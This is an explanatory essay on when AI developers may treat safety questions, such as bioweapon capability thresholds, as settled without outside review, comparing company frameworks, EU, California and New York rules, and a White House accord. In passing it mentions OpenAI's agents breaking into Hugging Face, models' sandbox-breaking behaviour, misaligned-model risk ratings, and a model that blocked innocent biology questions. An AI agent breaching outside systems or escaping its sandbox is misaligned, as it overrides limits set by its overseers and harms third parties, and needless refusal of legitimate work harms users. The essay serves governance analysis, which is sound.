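# When AI developers may treat a safety question as resolved without external review

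## What it means to treat a safety question as settled

Before releasing an advanced AI model, a developer must decide whether the model can do certain dangerous things and whether the measures against misuse work. Usually the developer makes an internal determination, in which its own staff run most of the tests, interpret the results and conclude that a question is settled. In an external review, people outside the company assess that conclusion and are free to reach and state their own. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about when an internal determination is enough.

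### From test results to a release

One such question is whether a new model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The AI company Anthropic faced this question when it released one model in two versions on 1 September 2026. It released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public with strict limits on biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits, to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published alongside the model, describes how the company got from tests to release.

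The tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Developers often run them on a version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide an ability. Three automated evaluations were relevant to the novice question. In two long virology tasks, the model had to plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern" was ten out of ten. Anthropic put little weight on that result because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that would.

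Anthropic then had to compare these scores with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or review. The relevant threshold, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did.

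So the release depended on safeguards that keep people from using a dangerous ability the model may well have, rather than on a finding that the model could not help a novice. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that monitor conversations and block some of them, controls on who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, the company judged the remaining risk low but not negligible, and released the model.

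When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help novices, so it added protections. A year later, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Adding safeguards is a sensible way to act under doubt, but someone still has to decide whether they are good enough. In a May 2025 report on the Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic conceded that it is difficult to identify a precise target for how robust they must be.

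### Two decisions, not one

In a release like this, the developer makes two decisions that are easy to confuse. It decides whether the model is safe in some respect and, often without announcing it, whether the answer is clear enough that nobody outside needs to check it. A clear-enough standard is a rule for making the second decision. It sets how certain a decision-maker must be before it may answer a question without referring it to someone else.

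The two do not always coincide, and the same release has an example. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its higher threshold, CB-2, which is for models that could stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, but the evidence was mixed. Biology experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none rated it as high as a world-leading specialist. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it 0. In a planning exercise on a crop disease, graders could not reliably distinguish the work of generalist biologists using the model from that of specialists using it, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it. On a test of RNA design and prediction that 57 people had also taken, the model's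 prediction scores were above the 90th percentile of the human participants. Anthropic weighed these results against the model's weaknesses. It rarely had new ideas, encouraged users in bad plans, and made errors that only an expert would catch.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside researchers examined the published evidence and agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But they called it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked a third party to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities or to verify the claims about CB-2. They pointed out that the verdict relied on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They also suspected that one test understated the model's abilities, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

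External specialists took part in the testing, and a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics, graded the RNA task, but Anthropic weighed the evidence they supplied. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, nobody outside the company saw all the evidence and reached a separate verdict on CB-2 before release.

A developer's decision to do without an outside check has to be judged on what it knew at the time, even if its answer was right and perhaps nothing was lost. A doctor who reads an ambiguous scan as harmless without asking a colleague takes a chance with the patient even when the reading is correct, and a doctor who does so every week will eventually miss a tumour. By Anthropic's own account, this case was also ambiguous. In June 2026 it described the CB-2 verdict on the previous model, Mythos 5, as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and it held the September verdict "with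 some uncertainty". It also gave both models wider biology safeguards that it had not applied to weaker ones. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as a sign that many real decisions fall in a grey area before a model has clearly crossed any threshold.

One can dispute the reviewers' conclusion. A company that responds to doubt by adding safeguards against the worse answer may have less need for a second opinion on which answer is true. But this argument is only as strong as the safeguards, and the company must make the same two decisions about them.

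### What "resolved" can mean

A developer that calls a question resolved may be making a claim of very different strength.

Treating a safety question as settled may mean treating it as closed for good. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template policy for AI developers by the independent evaluator METR, leaves out nuclear weapons because nuclear material is extremely difficult to get and a model could not overcome that obstacle. The obstacle is physical, so a better model would not remove it. Few questions about what AI can do are like this. For example, the answer to whether a model can help a novice cause harm became less reassuring with Claude Opus 4.

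More often the developer means that the question is closed for one model. Even then, it may be relying on its assessment of another model. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions) as very low because it judged that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already rated very low, and showed no new worrying traits. This reasoning avoids a great deal of repeated work, but it is only as sound as the earlier assessment. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its general estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, so it also has to revise any rating that relied on the old estimate.

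A developer may also mean that the question is closed until stated conditions change. Under a rule in METR's draft, a model that does about as well on biological tests as certain earlier models counts as dangerous unless future evidence, such as a laboratory study with real novices, indicates otherwise. A provisional answer can be reasonable if someone has written down what would reopen the question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), raised this issue about Anthropic's next model, released in November. Graders estimated that the teams' work in one biology exercise would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was still below CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have put it above. Unless the company answers that, reopening the question is left largely to its own discretion.

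Stated conditions for reopening a safety question also cover only the changes that someone thought of. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the chemical and biological risk from its models as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it corrected the February rating to low. It made the correction because the original rating had relied on a false belief about the safeguards, although no new model had appeared and no test score had changed.

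### Forms of external review

People who call for "external review" may mean any of several activities, which differ in what outsiders can see and what they can stop.

Outside testing can reveal an ability or behavior that a model's developer missed. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and a firm called Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such testing would not have revealed the gap on the contractor platforms, which had nothing to do with how the model behaves.

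They can also review the written argument. Developers put such arguments into risk reports, which are periodic documents on how much risk a company's models pose and why. The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models makes its case in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong, including that those abilities are stronger than it believes. A safety case is similar but has a more definite aim. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The difference matters because a developer can publish good evidence without completing the argument. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have presented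 decent evidence that their safeguards are robust, but not a full safety case.

A reviewer of the argument looks for missing steps and weak inferences, preferably with access to material left out of the public version. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that concerns models automating research, using some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR was judging the reasoning, and a conclusion may be true even if the reasons given for it are poor.

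An audit of procedure is narrower. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own policy, for example by publishing reports on time or giving its board the information it had promised. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a third party carries out such an audit about once a year, and the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the audit's scope. A company could therefore pass while holding a mistaken belief about its model.

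None of these three activities blocks a release by itself. Under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and outside comments are something for them to consider. A hostile review may embarrass a company into waiting, but it has no formal force unless the company has agreed in advance to give it some. METR's draft shows what such an agreement could look like. Before a developer uses a model internally that can do substantial AI research, both a governance board and a third-party organisation should approve its safety case. (The draft is a template, and METR does not present it as its ideal.)

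Regulatory approval differs in that the developer may not release a model until a public authority consents. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for reviewing models before deployment or for stopping a deployment. Governments can still interrupt a deployment by other means. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Such an order can take a model off the market without anyone first examining the developer's safety argument.

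### What the disagreement is about

Some people would let the developer's judgement stand because they think its staff know the model best. Others would let the developer decide alone only in clear cases and send the rest to outsiders. Similarly, under the European Union's acte clair doctrine, a final national court need not refer a question to the Court of Justice when there is no reasonable doubt about the answer. Still others want outsiders to review the conclusion however confident the developer is.

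How sure a developer must be before treating a safety question as settled depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Missing a dangerous ability could be catastrophic, but assuming danger everywhere also does harm, as biologists found when they asked Fable 5 innocent questions.

The middle position, which lets developers decide alone in clear cases, depends the most on whether evidence about AI can ever reach the required level. In practice, it will send nearly every question to outsiders if the evidence almost never makes an answer clear, and leave nearly every question with developers if they judge nearly every answer clear.

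People also disagree about whether outsiders find what insiders miss. Insiders have more access to the model and more time with it. But The Next Web reported that in April 2026 Anthropic learned only through an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to several of its models, including one of its most capable. This evidence is limited, because the information came from a tip rather than a review, and one case cannot show how often reviewers would do as well.

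Finally, companies may not apply such a rule faithfully when they gain from the release and also write the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and it now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not substitute for experts. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it also allows Anthropic to conclude that its models fall below the threshold, when they might have met the old one.

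## When current policies and laws let a developer decide alone

Rewording a threshold changes which safeguards a company must adopt, but it may not change who checks whether a model crosses it. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2, its policy still would not have required an outside reviewer. The policy's trigger for mandatory external review concerns automated AI research, not weapons. OpenAI's published policy lets the company decide whether to use outside testers, and American state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they did. By contrast, a European code of practice requires developers that sign it to use outside testers unless the new model is no more dangerous than an older one or they cannot find anyone qualified.

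### Anthropic's two conditions

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of public external review of its risk reports, and describes this as an experiment. The policy requires a full external review only when a risk report both covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted", meaning that the company removed important material from the public version.

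Anthropic itself decides whether a model counts as highly capable, based on whether the model has reached the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A dramatic acceleration of AI progress also meets the threshold. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

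The threshold is high: if more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. Checking whether the rate has doubled also requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stays level. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company therefore has to answer a hard scientific question before it knows whether it must let outsiders review its answers to other questions.

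The redaction condition is easier to apply. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would think important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report. Insiders judge what such a researcher would think. Any one of four can find that a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy), the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version conceals too much. This is a useful check because a misleading redaction would have to get past many informed people, but the employees cannot order a review.

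Requiring both conditions rests on the reasonable idea that readers who can see the important evidence can judge the conclusion without an appointed reviewer. Seeing the evidence helps when people disagree about how to weigh known facts, but not when the company has its facts wrong. Publishing every word of the February risk report, for example, would not have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms, because Anthropic did not know about it.

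Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of any risk report, even when neither condition is met, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Under the current text, it can also request a review of particular sections. It could therefore send the company's verdict on biological weapons to outside reviewers, even though the ordinary trigger does not cover that subject.

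But the Trust's power to request a review covers risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and not the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic gave its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 in a system card, so the Trust would have had to wait for a risk report that covered the model. By then, the public might have been using it for months. Anthropic may also carry out the requested review in private.

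Even when external review is mandatory, it need not begin until Anthropic has made its decision. Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from some trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have the final say, then approve it and decide on any plans to develop or deploy models. After the board and the Trust receive the approved report, Anthropic has a week to send it to the external reviewers, whom it asks to comment publicly within 30 days. The company says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

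The two officers can approve a report alone except when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. In that case, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve as well. This adds people with different interests to the decision, but they do not have to consult anyone outside Anthropic's governance.

The terms of a review are fairly strong when one happens. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income or reputation. They see everything except what Anthropic withholds to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the reasoning, say where they disagree and judge whether the redactions were justified. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The weakness is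 that the policy rarely requires Anthropic to start a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the AI governance research centre GovAI, observed that risk reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the main role to a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders. Staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that more research is needed. If the scores stay below preset levels, the group may conclude that the dangerous ability is absent and recommend no further action.

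If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group considers whether it is "confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group also decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. The framework covers a model if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address, so a new release can skip the process if OpenAI judges that an old report already addresses its risks.

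Under OpenAI's framework, outsiders test a model only if "we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" and independent testing is "available and feasible". The framework uses similar wording for outside attempts to break the company's safeguards. OpenAI's advisory group "may opt" to get an independent opinion on the evidence. The problem is that a company asks for help when it already has doubts. If staff are confident and wrong, the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to check their conclusion.

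In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate those abilities before deployment. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had found the model did meet the threshold. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it does not require outsiders to agree that they are adequate.

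These rules are changing. In July, OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by mid-August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

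OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the process since the breach. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. This improves on a single check before launch because, as the breach showed, a model can do damage inside the company. But the determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, both of which are internal.

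OpenAI's separate terms for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is sensible in some cases, such as when attackers could learn of an open security hole from the report. It also means that the public may learn of a fault only after the relevant decision has been made.

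Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) likewise leaves the decision to the company. Staff test models for "critical capability levels", the company's term for capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, they write a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before general release and, for some risks, before large-scale internal use. If the company concludes that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities.

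### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to have a committee of independent directors oversee both.

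Each also agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This commitment is stronger than Anthropic's policy in that it has no capability threshold and applies no matter how confident a company is.

The accord is weaker in what the auditor must examine, which is whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Checking that a company's classifiers were switched on would have been valuable on the contractor platforms, but an auditor could do that without considering whether the model can help build a weapon or whether the company should release it. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the published commitments do not require the company to release them. Business Standard's *US AI accord*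 points out that the accord also does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. OpenAI has cited the accord in explaining its November agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Europe's comparison with an earlier model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance by other means.

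Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter requires outside evaluators, in addition to the developer's own staff, to test a model for each systemic risk. The developer does not need outside evaluators if it has looked early and seriously for qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer is also exempt if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.

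The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the chapter's full process. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make a comparison, and must have no other good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets out what the new model has to satisfy:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
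- On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Suppose a developer released model A in March, after outside evaluators had tested it. In September it wants to release model B, which is cheaper to run and better at programming. On three biology benchmarks, A scored 64, 51 and 70, and B scores 63, 51 and 68. Both models have the same safeguards, and the developer's biologists can't think of any new way to misuse B. The developer may treat B as similarly safe for biological risk and release it without having outside evaluators test for that risk.

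On a hacking benchmark, however, A scored 40 and B scored 52. The difference is not negligible, so the developer needs outside evaluators for cyber risk. The two models score the same for loss of control, but the developer plans to let B work unattended for days on customers' computers, which A could not do. This wider access could make the same tendencies more dangerous, so B needs outside testing for that risk too. The developer then releases B with some of its safety questions tested externally and others answered only by the developer.

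This is a more exact standard for what counts as clear enough than "confident" or "if we deem". The developer has to judge whether anything relevant has got worse since a model that has already been through the process, which is usually easier than judging how sure it is about the absolute level of danger. The developer still chooses the benchmarks, runs them and decides which differences are negligible. Any mistake about the reference model also carries over to the comparison. For example, if everyone overlooked a dangerous ability in the reference model, the new model can have the same ability and pass.

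Under Measure 7.4 of the Code, a developer that used no outside evaluators must explain in its Model Report which exemption applied and how the model met the conditions. The report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The AI Office does not approve models before release, but a developer that stretches the exemption risks having to justify it to the Commission later. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes or a withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

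The same comparison also affects how long a developer can rely on an earlier safety conclusion. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian requirements. In it, the company commits to considering every six months whether the Model Reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

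The document also records that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. As with Anthropic and CB-1, this precaution brings stronger safeguards but no outside reviewer. OpenAI's only statement about outsiders is that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That wording cannot release OpenAI from Appendix 3.5, which binds signatories unless an exemption applies.

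Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing but not a separate judgment of the developer's whole argument. The evaluators measure what a model does, and the developer decides what their results mean and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, reviewers see the whole argument, but the company is seldom required to consult them.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

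California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

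SB 53 does not set a minimum for external involvement. A developer can decide every safety question alone and still comply, as long as it is honest about having done so. OpenAI could therefore use the phrase "may solicit" in the document that serves as its framework under the law. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing it.

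California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and could sue a company that promised external review in its published framework and then skipped it.

Companies can limit this exposure by keeping their more ambitious promises separate from their compliance frameworks. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", so breaking its two-condition rule would not automatically break California law. OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its Frontier Governance Framework.

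Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, which the public does not see, of any catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. In public documents, developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

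As amended in early 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Like that law, it relies on published frameworks and does not require developers to get an outsider's agreement before a release. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

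### When a provider finds its own system not high-risk

Article 6 of the EU AI Act explicitly sets out when a company may answer a safety question for itself, though it covers particular applications of AI rather than the dangerous abilities of general models. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and systems built for them normally count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people.

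The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that copies dates and job titles from applications into a table could qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, which rules out a program that builds a profile of each applicant.

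Article 6(4) of the EU AI Act lets a provider decide for itself that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. The provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the documents to national authorities on request. An authority that has good reason to think the provider is wrong can examine the system and, if it finds the system high-risk, order the provider to make it comply with the rules for high-risk systems. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

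For most uses in Annex III other than biometrics, even the provider of a high-risk system carries out its own conformity assessment, without an outside examiner. A provider that finds its system not high-risk therefore mainly avoids duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed ending the registration of systems that providers themselves exempt, but the negotiators kept it. Registration helps enforcement because an authority is unlikely to ask for the file on a system it does not know exists.

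### The rules compared

| Rule | When outsiders must take part | Who judges whether the condition is met | What the developer writes | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A risk report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted, or the Trust requests a review | Anthropic judges capability; the chief executive, scaling officer, board or Trust can find the redactions significant | Risk report, with redactions disclosed | Public (redacted); at least 200 staff, board, Trust and any reviewers (full or nearly full) |
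| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No fixed trigger; OpenAI seeks outside testing if it thinks a deployment warrants it | Safety Advisory Group and leadership | Capabilities Report and, where needed, Safeguards Report | Advisory group and leadership; public gets results and reasoning, sometimes redacted |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | No fixed trigger for external review | Corporate governance bodies | Safety case when a model reaches a critical level | Governance bodies; authorities in some serious cases |
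| White House accord (voluntary) | Standing commitment to an external auditor or evaluator of controls | No capability condition; each company arranges its own assessment | The accord prescribes no format | Independent board committee |
| EU Code of Practice | For each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer or no qualified evaluator is available | Developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | Model Report justifying any exemption | AI Office; public sees at most a summary |
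| California's SB 53 | Never; developers disclose how far they used third parties | Developer | Framework and a report for each new frontier model | Public; state office receives summaries on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Never; disclosure rules close to California's | Developer | Published framework and disclosures | Public and state oversight office |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) and (4) | Not before sale; authorities can examine the finding later | Provider | Assessment that a listed system is not high-risk | Authorities on request; registration in an EU database |

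## The case for relying on the developer's own judgement

Most of these rules leave the decision with the developer, and many people in the industry and the US government think it belongs there. President Trump says the companies "understand that they have to self-police" in the Associated Press' *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, agrees in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*: "First and foremost, it is on them to make their products safe."

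The more careful versions of this view still give outsiders a role. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. Developers bring in outsiders when they expect to learn something useful. On this view, the developer should decide whether a second opinion is worth having.

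### Knowledge and the supply of reviewers

A test score means little without knowing how the staff got it. To repeat an evaluation, an outsider needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum says are often difficult to provide. Small changes in wording, or in the setting that controls how random the answers are, can alter the result. The people who trained the model know what went into it and which strange results they have traced to a bug. An outsider with a few weeks of access must spend part of that time learning these things.

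The Frontier Model Forum observes that replication often reveals mistakes in the developer's testing, such as programming errors and biased scoring. The staff who built a method understand it best, but they may also have stopped questioning it. Their knowledge is a good reason to have them run and explain the tests, but it does less to justify skipping checks by others.

Qualified outsiders are also scarce. According to the Forum, few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and few experts combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with skill at drawing out a model's abilities. There are no common technical standards, so different assessors' results may not be comparable. Anthropic likewise says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its risk reports. A poor review can do harm by making a company overconfident.

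Even fewer reviewers qualify if they must be independent. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending METR is independent" in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), because he thinks METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Government evaluators may lack independence for a different reason. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, supposedly an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office.

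The shortage is a good reason not to require outside review of every safety question immediately. But it partly results from low demand, so it is a weak reason never to require such review. Few firms will train specialists in AI and biological weapons if developers hire them only when they choose to. Anthropic does not defend the present arrangement as ideal, and its policy says that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

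### Secrets, delay and blame

An outside evaluator may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and a full description of the safeguards can help an attacker get around them. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Both concerns came up while experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA complained of "burdensome external risk assessments" and said the draft's transparency and copyright duties threatened trade secrets.

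*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the draft Code's expectation that developers give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to models. The submission described this as far beyond existing practice, in which a few chosen assessors get access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It argued that the Code should recognise other methods used after a model's release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). These methods do find faults, but only after the public has the model.

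The security concern deserves weight because nobody can recall a stolen copy of an unrestricted model. But the risk reviewers add depends on how many people already have access. A dozen vetted evaluators would have added little to the risk from the tens of thousands of people on Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms.

Review also takes time from people who could be looking for faults. According to the submission, the draft's six-monthly reports would divert safety engineers into producing "redundant documentation". Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that Google's Kent Walker said the Code as a whole risked slowing AI development and deployment in Europe.

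New models now arrive so quickly that external review may not keep up. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". At that pace, a reviewer who takes the 30 days that Anthropic allows may finish when the next model is nearly ready. Robinson still called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law", and did not conclude that companies should check themselves. If models arrive faster than outsiders can examine them, the options are to skip the examination or to slow the pace of new models, and the speed alone does not show which is better.

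Another argument is that external approval blurs responsibility for harm. Sacks objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". If a regulator approves a model that later causes harm, the company can cite the approval and the regulator can cite the company's data. A company that decides alone takes all the blame, so it has more reason to check a model carefully before releasing it.

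This is a serious objection to an approval that shields the company from lawsuits, but a much weaker one to a review that leaves the decision with the company. An architect who asks a second engineer to check a beam is still responsible for the building. Sacks himself seems to allow for this. He called transparency and auditing standards a good idea as long as the auditors are truly independent of AI companies, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying a Bloomberg interview.

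### Checks inside the company

A developer can have its directors and other employees check the work of the team that built the model, so the developer's own judgement need not be that team's judgement.

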